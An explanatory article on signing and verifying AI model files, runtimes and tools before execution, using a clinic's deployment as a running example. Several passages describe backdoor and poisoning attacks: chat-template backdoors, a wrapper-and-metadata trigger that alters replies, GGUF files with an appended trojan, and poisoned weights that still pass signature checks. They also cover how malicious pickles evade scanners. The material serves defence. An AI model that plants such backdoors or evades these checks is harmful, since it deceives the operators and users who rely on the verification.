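# Signed AI models, runtimes and tools: verification before execution against allow and revocation catalogues

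## What does it mean to verify an AI system before it runs?

Verifying an AI system before it runs means checking its files against evidence from their publisher and against lists of what may and may not run. A machine does this before it loads the files. Phones, operating systems and package managers have long checked signatures on ordinary programs before installing or starting them. AI systems add new kinds of file to check, especially model weights, which can be many gigabytes in size and which nobody can read for hidden faults as a programmer reads source code.

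### The parts of a running system

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they account for nearly all of its size. A model also comes with some small files. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions, such as the number of layers. A tokenizer cuts text into the units that the model takes as input. A chat template turns a conversation into a single piece of text in the format used in the model's training. The template is a small program that runs before every reply. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviour in models by changing the template, without changing any weights. Some models also come with Python files, because a configuration file cannot describe their design. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) examined around 45,000 repositories with such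 custom code.

The runtime is the software and hardware that load and run the model, including serving code, libraries, drivers and firmware. Operators often pack the software into a container image, which bundles a program with the libraries it needs. The runtime may also connect the model to tools, which are programs the model can call, for instance to search a database. For each tool, the model gets a tool definition, a text with the tool's name, description and input format. Agent skills are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an AI agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. An artifact is any file or set of files that goes into the system. One system usually contains artifacts from several publishers who have never dealt with each other.

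### Digests, signatures and manifests

All the checks depend on hash functions. A hash function takes input of any length and returns a short output of fixed length, called the digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or a 14 GB file. NIST, the US standards institute, says its approved functions are designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance, or find two different inputs that share a digest. In practice, a digest therefore identifies one exact sequence of bytes, but it doesn't measure how similar two files are. A harmless re-save of the same weights in another format changes the digest as much as sabotage does.

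The record for an artifact A holds its digest d = H(A), where H is a hash function. A machine that receives a file A′ computes H(A′) and compares it with d. A mismatch proves that the bytes differ, but a match proves only that the file agrees with the record. Dhekne (2026) points out in *Modelstamp* that an attacker who can replace both the file and an unprotected record can make the two match.

Digital signatures protect the record. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives out the public one. The signer then computes a signature from the digest and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits this digest and came from a holder of the private key. HMAC takes less computation and uses one secret shared by maker and checker. It works inside a single organisation, but Dhekne's tests confirmed, as expected, that everyone who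 can check a mark can also forge one, so it cannot identify a publisher.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the verifier needs another way to learn whose it is. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a certification authority confirms the signer's identity and issues a certificate, a signed statement that ties the signer to the key. Each verifying machine checks certificates against trust anchors, which are generally certificates that somebody installed on it earlier. If an attacker can add a trust anchor, no later check on that machine can be trusted.

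A model is a folder of files, so the signer lists each file and its digest in a manifest, then signs the manifest. A single signature can thus cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes such a format for the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body.

### Five meanings of "trusted"

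People who call a model trusted may be answering any of five questions: whether its bytes are unchanged, who signed it, who made it (and from what and how), whether it may run on a given system, and whether it is safe. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others.

The easiest thing to verify is that the bytes have not changed. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who swaps a model's code on a mirror site or in a machine's local cache while the original repository stays clean. Comparing digests exposes that swap immediately. Software projects commonly record the digests of the packages they depend on, but Nesbitt (2026) observes in *Signing is for the bad days* that such a record shows only that the bytes have not changed since it was made. If they were already wrong at that point, the digests will still match.

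A verifier must check that a model's signature is valid and that it comes from the expected signer, because an impostor can validly sign its own model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's working group on AI, said on the OpenSSF podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that several accounts on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, offer versions of Meta's Llama. One account is Meta's, and others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name is not enough.

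Provenance is evidence of who made an artifact, from what and by which process. Nesbitt gives the example of xz, a compression program in which an attacker hid a backdoor that was in the release archive but never in the public source code. The attacker was a maintainer of the project and had the authority to prepare that archive by hand, so checking only the signer would not have revealed a problem. Google (2023) conceded that a signature "cannot answer every question" about a model and recommended adding SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Under this specification, the build system issues a signed account of how it produced an artifact and from which inputs.

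Each organisation decides for itself what may run on its machines. A genuine, well-documented model may still be one that the organisation has not tested or has no licence to use. An allow catalogue lists what may run, and the machine blocks everything else. A revocation catalogue lists artifacts, versions or keys that were once trusted, or could pass as trusted, and that machines must now block.

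Safety is the hardest of the five, and cryptography helps least with it. Maruseac thinks that nobody can tell from the weights whether a model is malicious, and that users find out only when they run it. He also mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved intermediate state of the weights. If the model were signed at the end of such a job, the damaged weights would still pass verification. When Google released a model-signing library in 2025, it said that users can rely on the signed model if the training infrastructure is trustworthy and free of compromise.

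| Question | Signature | Allow catalogue | Revocation catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the bytes unchanged? | Yes, since signing | Yes, if its entries are digests | No |
| Who signed them? | The holder of a particular key | No | Only whether that key has lost trust |
| Who made them, and how? | Only if the signer also signs provenance | No | No |
| May they run here? | No | Yes | Only a "no" for listed items |
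| Are they safe? | No | Only as far as the approver tested | Only for known faults |

The bottom row is the weak one because an approver's tests and a public record of known faults, though useful, both depend on somebody having looked in the right place. Later sections discuss what each list can and cannot cover.

### Why the check comes before loading

Many model files run a program when opened because they use pickle, the standard way to save objects in Python, the language of most machine learning. A pickle file contains a sequence of instructions that a small virtual machine inside Python follows to rebuild the saved object. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain the two instructions that matter most for security. One imports a Python function by name, and the other calls that function with arguments taken from the file. Legitimate model files use these instructions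 to reconstruct their arrays of weights, but an attacker can use them to import and call `os.system`, which passes a command of the attacker's choosing to the operating system.

A malicious command in a pickle file runs while the file is still opening, before the user has a model to inspect. A check that starts afterwards is too late, and the attacker's code may already have tampered with the checking program. The documentation for Python's *pickle* warns, "Only unpickle data you trust", and suggests signing data to detect tampering.

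Pickle is becoming less common, though how much less is hard to say. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found them in 9.3% of 10,023 repositories above a similar threshold. The two figures are not directly comparable because Qin and colleagues counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the earlier count included older ones, where pickle copies remain. Probably most new popular models avoid pickle, but many older pickle files are still in use. Even among the new repositories, the most popular pickle file, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

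Scanners and restricted loaders also defend against malicious models, but unlike signatures, they don't identify the publisher. Scanners check a pickle file for suspicious instructions without executing it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, raised false alarms on 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless models and missed none of 92 malicious ones. Kellas and colleagues built malicious models that two leading scanners failed to detect. Restricted loaders permit only a short list of functions, which can block harmless models too. The one in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, could not load at least one model in 219 of the 1,426 pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled.

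A better remedy is a file format that contains no executable code. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, a safetensors file consists of a simple header and raw numerical data, and loading one cannot run arbitrary code. This solves the pickle problem but does not make the other files in the model's folder safe. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (2026) reported three flaws in a model-loading library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Another library, Transformers, had a milder fault. It asks for the user's consent before running Python files from a model repository, but CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) reports that versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 saved one such file to disk before asking, although they did not run it without consent.

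Attackers have also found a way to use a data-only format. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models in GGUF, a format that packs weights and chat template into one file (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). The five had 2,428 downloads in total. In two of them, the attacker had appended a Windows trojan after the weights, where loaders never read. The attacker later rewrote the chat templates so that the model would begin each answer with a command for the user to copy, which unpacked the trojan when run. Nothing executed when the model loaded. A machine with the first version's digest on record would have refused the rewritten file, but the first version also contained the trojan, and the attacker could have put a valid signature on both.

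### The procedure, and a clinic that follows it

The enforcement point is the component that performs the check and can stop execution. For each artifact it takes these steps:

1. Compute the digest of every file and compare it with the manifest.
2. Verify the signature on the manifest, and confirm that the signer is the one expected for this artifact.
3. Find the artifact in the allow catalogue.
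4. Confirm that neither the artifact nor the signing key is in a current revocation catalogue.
5. Load those same files if every step succeeded, and otherwise refuse.

An item on both lists does not run, because revocation overrules earlier approval. Step 4 requires a current revocation catalogue because an old one still carries a valid signature, so whoever controls the server can keep serving last month's copy, which lacks the new entry. Nesbitt describes how The Update Framework, a design for secure software updates, counters this with a short-lived signed statement that the lists are fresh. The statement's expiry alerts the machine that its lists may be out of date. A machine that cannot get a fresh list must either refuse to run the artifact (fail closed) or run it anyway (fail open).

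Suppose a clinic uses a language model to summarise referral letters. The model is open-weight, which means its developer publishes the weights for download, and its folder is 14 GB. The model runs in a serving container from a software vendor and uses one tool, from a third company, to read scanned documents. The clinic's IT manager tested this combination in the spring and added the digests of all three artifacts to the clinic's allow catalogue.

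Each time the server starts, the enforcement point reads the whole model folder to compute its digests. Dhekne measured a similar check at about 307 to 312 MiB per second. At that rate, 14 GB would take roughly 45 seconds, though the largest file in the benchmark was 1 GiB and the clinic's disk may be slower or faster. The container and the tool then go through the same steps. The container matters as much as the model because, as Dhekne notes, the libraries around a model can change without changing the model or its digest.

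If somebody alters one line of the chat template on the download server, the check fails at step 1. A stranger's re-upload under a similar name, with a matching manifest and a valid signature, passes step 1 but fails step 2 because the stranger is not the developer. The developer's own next release passes both steps but is blocked at step 3 until the IT manager has tested it. If the developer withdraws the approved version after finding a backdoor, step 4 blocks it the next time it starts, provided the withdrawal has reached the clinic's copy of the list.

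Every verification step still succeeds if the model misreads a smudged dosage. The steps also succeed if a referral letter contains text written to mislead the model, because the letter arrives after the check and is not listed in any manifest.

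## How is a model signed, and what does the signature prove?

The clinic's first two checks compare the model's files with a manifest and confirm who signed it. Both depend on a small signature file that the developer publishes next to the model. Engineers at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer led the design of a common format for this file, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The software for making and checking the signatures reached version 1.0 in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025), and the format's specification followed in June.

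### The layers of an OMS signature

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes the format. The signing tool first computes a digest of every file in the model's folder. It can split a very large file into pieces and hash them in parallel on several processors. The tool then writes each file's path and digest into a manifest, which is an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software.

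The signer signs the statement, and the tool puts the statement and signature in one envelope. A Sigstore bundle, named after an open-source signing project, wraps the envelope and adds the material for checking the signature, such as a certificate. The bundle is a separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model.

Suppose the folder holds files f₁ to fₙ at paths p₁ to pₙ. The manifest is M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))}, where H is a hash function, and the signature is s = Sign(k, M), where k is the private key. The verifier uses the public key to check s against M. It then hashes the files on its own disk to build a second manifest, M′, and accepts the model only if M′ = M.

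Suppose the clinic's model had just three files. The table shows invented four-character digests in place of the 64-character digests that SHA-256 produces.

| File | Signed manifest | One file changed | One file added | One file deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | 8f2a | 8f2a | 8f2a | 8f2a |
| `config.json` | 51c0 | 51c0 | 51c0 | missing |
| `chat_template.jinja` | e7d4 | 03b9 | e7d4 | e7d4 |
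| `helper.py` | not listed | absent | c615 | absent |
| Result | | fails | fails | fails |

An attacker who changes the template could also write 03b9 into the manifest, but the signature covers the manifest, so verification would then fail. To demonstrate the case in the last column, Red Hat deleted `config.json` from a signed IBM model, and verification failed.

The added file also fails verification, unless the user has set the tool to ignore files that are not in the manifest. This option was introduced in version 1.1.0, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. Ignoring a stray text file is harmless, but it is much riskier to ignore a Python script that the loader might run.

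A file that the signer left out is a worse problem. If the developer had told the tool to skip `chat_template.jinja`, the manifest would have two lines, and anyone could rewrite the template without breaking the signature. Since version 1.1.0, the tool has recorded the names of skipped files in the signature, and it can skip the same files again when it verifies. Users can read that list, but those who only look for "Verification succeeded" may never learn that the template was not checked.

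Developers could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that users could then mix signed files from different sets. An attacker could pair one release's weights with another's template, and every signature would still be valid. One signature over the whole list prevents this.

The verifying software can also have bugs. According to Sigstore's release notes, version 1.0.1 fixed one that made the command-line tool report success even when verification failed. A script that relied on that result would have loaded a model even if it had been altered.

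### What the verifier must already know

An impostor's bundle also contains a working key, so the verifier must know in advance which signer to expect. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the OMS software, gives a default method for signing but none for verifying, because no default would be sensible. The information the verifier needs depends on how the developer signed.

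With a plain key pair, the verifier must get the developer's public key from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. A key from the same web page as the model is little help, since whoever altered the model could have replaced the key too. Once the verifier has the right key, the check works offline. However, a bare key has no name or expiry date attached, and a developer who has to replace it must reach every user who saved the old one.

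When a model is signed with an organisation's certificate, the verifier needs the root certificate of the authority that vouches for the signer. The authority may be public or the organisation's own. The organisation can change its signing key without contacting every user, because the authority also vouches for the new key. If the authority serves many organisations, the verifier must also check that the certificate names the expected signer.

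NVIDIA signs this way. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* instructs users to fetch the company's certificate from NGC, the online catalogue that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled NGC could therefore give a new user a false certificate along with a false model. A certificate that the user saved earlier or got from another source would be safer.

The third method is Sigstore's "keyless" signing. It does use a key, but only for one signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends it as the default for every training pipeline, and it works as follows:

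1. The signer logs in with an account at Google, GitHub or Microsoft. An automated job can use the identity that its cloud platform gives it.
2. Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign a model.
3. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key, which the signer doesn't need to keep.
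4. Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, records the event and returns a proof that the entry is in the log.

The certificate and the proof go into the bundle. The certificate soon expires, but users can still verify the model years later, because the timestamp in the log shows that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

A verifier needs to know the signer's login identity and the provider that confirms it. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to expect a particular IBM email address and IBM's own login service. The provider matters because a careless one might let a stranger claim the same address. The verifier also needs Sigstore's public keys, and an organisation that runs a private copy of Sigstore has to distribute that copy's keys itself.

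A company can monitor the log to discover signatures that somebody else made in its name, and Sigstore advises signers to do this. The log doesn't block such signatures, so a user who verifies the model before the company notices will get a successful result. *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far when it suggests that monitoring means a rogue insider "cannot release new models" under the company's name. An insider can still release one despite the monitoring, but probably can't keep it secret for long.

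The log also does not show where a user's copy came from. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that an artifact uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both. An organisation that accepts models from only one registry must therefore enforce that rule another way.

A clinic that takes models from two or three developers probably only needs to save each developer's public key. Keyless signing makes more sense on a public site with thousands of publishers, because most of them would struggle to keep a private key safe for years.

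### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025 and calls itself the first major model hub to offer signatures. IBM provides signatures for its Granite family of open-weight models, but labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change. IBM's instructions require a version of the software from October 2025, so they date from then or later.

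It is less clear how far Kaggle, Google's site for sharing datasets and models, has adopted signing. In a talk at DevConf.CZ (2025), Maruseac described work to build signing into Kaggle. HiddenLayer says Kaggle is "actively adopting" OMS, but OpenSSF calls the same work an experiment. None of these sources shows that a typical model on Kaggle is signed.

The available counts are old and cover signatures on commits, not on models. A commit is a saved set of changes, and its signature identifies who made them. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders could not easily check these signatures because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys at the time, so *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) had to rely on the site's own "verified" label.

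There seems to be no count from 2025 or 2026 of how many public models have OMS signatures, or of how many users verify them. The number of users who verify may be hard to obtain, because verification happens on the user's own machine and leaves no public record. It is probably low, because many operators will skip a step they have to add by hand. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) examined how servers fetch models and concluded that producers do sign, but that enforcement during the download "remains manual".

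### Sentry: hashing on the graphics processor

Verification takes time, which is one reason to skip it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that a CPU needs up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a language model that is small by current standards, with 1.6 billion parameters. Ordinary hashing is slow because each step needs the result of the previous one. Checking on the CPU also conflicts with GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology that moves files from storage straight into the graphics processor's (GPU's) memory.

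Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, computes the digest on the GPU once the weights are there. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes all the blocks in parallel. It then builds a Merkle tree by hashing the resulting digests in pairs, level by level, until one remains. Sentry puts this final digest in the same kind of statement, envelope and bundle that OMS uses.

PyTorch scatters a model's layers across GPU memory, so Gan and Ghodsi compared several ways of hashing them. Copying all of GPT2-XL into one continuous block took an extra 8.6 GB of memory. Hashing the layers in place took an extra 54 MB and was usually fastest, at 11 to 269 times the speed of the CPU baseline. The 269-times speedup was with SHA-3, a newer hash function. With SHA-256, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times, because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. Signing the result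 added about 9 milliseconds.

Training data needs a different method, since training programs shuffle their samples and often mix several sources. Sentry computes a digest for each sample and adds the digests using lattice hashing, so the order of the samples doesn't affect the sum. It keeps a running total for each data provider and compares it with the total the provider signed. In a test with small batches, these checks took 13% of data-processing time for an image dataset and 5% for a text dataset. On a CPU, they took 41% and 76%.

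For datasets, though, Sentry cannot check the total until the program has processed every sample, and by then the model may have trained on altered data. Sentry can then flag the run for the operator to discard, but it cannot keep the altered samples out of training.

The model check has a similar weakness. Sentry hashes weights that are already in memory, so it can't stop a pickle file from running a malicious command as it opens. The digest covers the model's layers but not its configuration or chat template. Sentry also works only on NVIDIA GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi tested no model larger than GPT2-XL.

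### Files outside the signature

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) tested what an attacker can do with those other files. The attack left the weights unchanged. It changed a wrapper script, which assembles the prompt and edits the model's reply before the user sees it, and a metadata file of settings that the wrapper reads.

The attack splits its trigger between the wrapper, which contains a hidden marker, and the metadata file, which contains two digests, so somebody who inspects only one of the files sees little that looks suspicious. When the wrapper runs, it recomputes one digest from the marker and a secret key, and the other from its own text. If both match the metadata, it alters the reply. In most tests the alteration was a harmless banner.

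Without defences, the altered output got through in 91% to 100% of cases on the five main models. When a signature covered the weights but not the wrapper or the metadata, the rate was 75% to 82%. This drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps, because the trigger worked every time its conditions held, and a signature on the weights cannot affect a script that runs after the model has answered. Arif and colleagues attribute the cases where the altered output did not get through to how outputs were displayed, parsed and filtered.

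Benchmarks would not have exposed the attack either. Accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 91.3% to 90.8%, and most other scores changed about as little. Only image captions scored clearly worse, because the test counted the banner as part of the caption.

If the publisher signs the wrapper and the metadata together with the weights, any later change to them means that they no longer match the signed manifest. Arif and colleagues say that this blocks the attack "by construction". That is true if the wrapper is in the signed bundle and the user checks that the signature is the original publisher's. The model's signature doesn't protect a programmer who copies a wrapper from a tutorial.

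A practical difficulty with the attack as tested is that the attacker's secret key must be available on the victim's machine. Simpler attacks don't need a key. Fogel and colleagues, for example, planted their backdoors by editing only the chat template. Signing the whole folder also protects against that, since the template is one of its files.

### Converted copies

A developer's signature may not cover the file that people run, even if the developer signs every file in the release. Many users run a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. Somebody other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't apply to it because its bytes are different.

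Whoever makes a converted copy of a model can sign it, but that signature only identifies the signer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a backdoored copy. To tie the copy to the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the digests, which requires a record of everything that affects the output.

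Liu and Tsai looked for such records in the 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no suitable file. None of the other 198 recorded enough to repeat the conversion with certainty, and all of them left out how the conversion program had been compiled and for which processor. This matters because some processors round once when they compute a × b + c, and others round twice. The tiny difference in the result can change the scale that the program chooses for a block of weights, and with it the bytes in the file.

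The gap looks fairly easy to close. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories of Qwen models, and the published information was enough for only one. After they supplied the rounding setting and, where it was missing, a list of the number format used in each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of the eight exactly on one common type of processor. The eighth came from an older version of the conversion program, and they did not find the right settings for it. Turning off the single-rounding shortcut made the program's output identical on the two platforms they compared, with no detectable loss of quality.

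Many conversions take a calibration file as input, which records how much each weight matters on sample text. This file has to come from the converter. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different values, which changed 141 of the 335 arrays of weights in the finished model. They recommend that the converter publish the original file and sign a manifest of all the inputs.

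Accepting a rebuilt copy is safe only if it matches exactly, though allowing near matches would be easier. Liu and Tsai tested near matching by measuring how far honest copies differ from one another, then looking for changes that stood out. Their method caught random tampering above a certain amount but missed an edit aimed at a few chosen weights. Even an exact match shows only that whoever converted the model did so honestly. If the developer's own weights contain a backdoor, a faithful conversion will reproduce it.

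### Why poisoned weights verify

An attacker can put a backdoor in the weights without touching any file after training. For example, the attacker can add training examples that teach the model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Training finishes normally, and the developer signs the manifest M. Verification correctly succeeds, as it did for the checkpoint that the interns corrupted, because these are the weights that the developer released. M depends on the training data only through the finished weights.

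An attacker may not need access to the developer's systems. Gan and Ghodsi cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on datasets made up of links to web content. When a domain name in such a dataset expires, anyone can buy it and change what later users download. Signed digests of the original content would expose the change, but would not help if the content was already harmful when the dataset's creator signed it.

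*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter the weights between the end of training and publication. It also proposes that developers sign claims about how they made the model, including which data they used, and about properties such as test scores. Signing makes a developer answerable for these claims, because a user who finds one to be false can stop trusting that developer's signatures. It doesn't make the claims true, and CoSAI accepts that signing cannot guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

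Signed records of training data would be most useful after someone discovers that a dataset was poisoned, because they would show which models to withdraw. OMS doesn't yet provide them, but in June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources among the details they hoped to add to the format.

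## How can the runtime be verified?

The clinic's summaries depend on the files in the model's folder and on the libraries, serving program, driver and firmware used to run the model. If any of that software changes, the same weights can give different answers or become unsafe to run. The digest of the clinic's serving container covers the serving program and the libraries packed with it, but not the graphics driver or the firmware, which are outside the container.

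### Same weights, different runtime

A new version of a numerical library may add the same numbers in a different order. Computers round as they go, so the totals differ slightly, which may lead a language model to pick a different word early on and then write a different reply. Other kinds of model may not load properly under a new library version. Dhekne notes that scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, doesn't support loading a model under a different version from the one that saved it, and warns users who try.

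A bug in the runtime can let an attacker in even when every model file is genuine. The serving program is exposed because it takes requests from the network. Drivers and firmware are at least as sensitive. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that a GPU needs the model's code and data unencrypted in its memory while it computes. A malicious driver could read or change the weights after the enforcement point has checked the files.

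In May 2026, NVIDIA published a security bulletin about its GPU drivers that covered CVE-2026-24187, a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The flaw is a use-after-free, which means the driver keeps using memory after releasing it, and an attacker may be able to put other data there before the driver uses it again. In a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a company asked whether it had to patch GPU servers on a financial firm's closed network, given that an attacker would need local access to the machine.

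A closed network makes it harder for an attacker to get local access, but a malicious pickle file brought in from outside would provide it. A model's signature is valid on both patched and unpatched servers, so checking it does not verify the driver.

### Recording the software environment

Modelstamp, a Python library that Dhekne described in September 2026, records some details of the runtime when a developer saves a model. It writes a manifest next to the model file with the file's name, size and SHA-256 digest. The manifest also lists the model's type, the Python version and implementation, the platform, the time, and the installed versions of up to nine packages. The developer can add an HMAC to protect these fields.

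A typical Python installation contains many packages that have nothing to do with a given model, and warnings about all of them would soon become a nuisance. Modelstamp therefore compares only the packages it considers relevant. For a scikit-learn model, these are scikit-learn itself and three supporting libraries. Let R be the set of relevant packages, v(p) the recorded version of package p, and v′(p) the version installed now. The changed packages are then

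D = {p in R : v′(p) ≠ v(p), or p is missing}.

Modelstamp reports environment drift if D is not empty, or if the Python version, implementation or platform has changed. It checks the model's digest separately, so there are four possible results.

| Model file | Environment | Meaning | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | Nothing recorded has changed | Load |
| Mismatch | Match | The file has changed | Refuse |
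| Match | Drift | The software around the file has changed | Warn, then load |
| Mismatch | Drift | Both have changed | Refuse |

A warning is a sensible default for drift because many updates have no effect on a model. Users who want a stricter check can make Modelstamp refuse instead. However, drift only means a difference from the record, and the record may describe a vulnerable version. A server that has missed a year of security fixes can therefore still match its record, and installing the fixes would trigger the warning.

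Dhekne tested Modelstamp's drift detection in 14 scenarios, each time saving a model in one isolated environment and checking it in another. Ten scenarios included a relevant change, such as scikit-learn going from version 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and four did not. Modelstamp reported exactly the expected packages in all 14. In one scenario, six unrelated packages changed along with scikit-learn, and Modelstamp reported only scikit-learn. Dhekne presents these results as evidence that the software follows its own rules, but they don't measure how often it would catch a real problem.

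Eight further scenarios tested attacks on the model and its manifest. Modelstamp rejected four of them:

- a changed model with the original manifest
- a changed digest in the manifest
- an unsigned pair of files in place of a signed pair
- a pair signed with an unknown key

Modelstamp accepted the other four, by design: a complete replacement of an unsigned pair, an edited model description in an unsigned manifest, a forgery by a holder of the shared key, and a replay, which puts an old valid pair back in place of the current one. Replay doesn't require the key, so a clinic could end up running last year's model, including its faults, while every check succeeds. Dhekne names version counters and trusted timestamps as possible remedies for replay, but Modelstamp has neither.

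The check took a median of 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file. These times cover only the file check, because the test manifests listed no relevant packages to compare. The operating system had already cached the files, so a first read from a slow disk would take longer.

Modelstamp would do less for the clinic than these results suggest. The nine packages it tracks are mostly tools for statistics and tabular data, and PyTorch is not among them. For a typical language model, the tested version would compare little more than the Python version and the platform. It doesn't record the GPU driver or CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs. It also runs on the machine it checks, so an attacker who controls the operating system can replace it with a program that always reports success.

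### Measurement and the hardware-signed report

Remote attestation lets an outside verifier decide whether to trust a machine. The machine reports what it has loaded, its hardware signs the report, and the verifier compares the report with reference values, which are the measurements expected from approved hardware and software.

The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the mechanism depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which the processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and encrypts its memory. The machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read that memory. The protected area now often holds a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential VM.

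When a confidential VM starts, the processor hashes the VM's initial contents to produce a measurement. The verifier then sends a nonce, a single-use random value. The processor returns a signed report containing the measurement, details of the hardware and its firmware, and the nonce. A chain of certificates connects the signing key to the processor's manufacturer. An attacker who recorded an earlier report can't reuse it because it contains the wrong nonce, a protection that Modelstamp lacks.

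NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs produce their own reports. Much of the system is closed, so Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works on the H100 partly from patents and intercepted traffic. As the GPU starts, a small security processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on firmware before launching it. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture. Only a different security processor can use that key, and it probably also produces the report.

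NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service says that the company also generates the reference values with each build of its driver and firmware, signs them, and distributes them online in files called Reference Integrity Manifests. The values cover the GPU's hardware configuration, firmware and running state, along with the microcode that the driver loads onto the GPU. The list doesn't include the larger part of the driver, which runs on the CPU, so the measurement of the confidential VM has to cover that part.

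The GPU's protection needs a confidential VM because the VM configures the GPU and holds all the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who breaks into the VM also defeats the GPU's protection.

### Releasing the key to the weights

A failed report does not by itself stop a model from running. A developer can make the result binding by encrypting the weights and giving the key only to machines that pass. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out such a design for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on many machines:

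1. The model's developer signs the container image, encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The platform's operator and its software supplier register the reference values.
2. Kubernetes chooses a suitable machine, and the container starts inside a measured confidential VM.
3. Software in the VM requests the key from a key broker. It obtains a fresh nonce and collects evidence about the CPU, GPU, VM, container and security policy.
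4. The broker has the evidence checked against the reference values. It refuses the key if the evidence is stale, the firmware or VM is unexpected, a security feature is off, or a certificate has lost its validity through revocation.
5. If everything passes, the broker sends the key over a secure channel. The server reads the weights in protected memory and starts accepting requests.

The broker enforces this check. An operator can't skip it, as they could an ordinary signature check, because the weights are unreadable without the key. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version of the design for virtual machines, validated on servers with Blackwell GPUs and AMD processors using software from the security company Fortanix.

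Encrypting the weights helps only if they are secret. The clinic's model is open-weight, so anyone can download an unencrypted copy and run it on an unchecked machine. The clinic could instead encrypt other data, such as its referral letters, and release the key only to a server that passes attestation. ANSSI recommends linking the decryption of sensitive data to attestation in this way.

### Revoked drivers and firmware

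NVIDIA can withdraw a bad driver or firmware version by revoking the certificate behind its reference file. During attestation, the verifier checks with an online service that each certificate is still good. This request has its own nonce, so an attacker can't replay an old "good" response. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the result gives the status of the driver and firmware certificates separately, with the reason for any revocation.

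NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or firmware version "is no longer usable" and that the user must switch to an unrevoked one. If the GPU's own certificate is revoked, NVIDIA recommends replacing the device. A milder status, `CERT_HOLD`, produces a warning in the attestation result. In the certificate standard, a hold is a suspension the issuer can later lift. Operators therefore need to decide in advance whether a machine with this warning gets the key.

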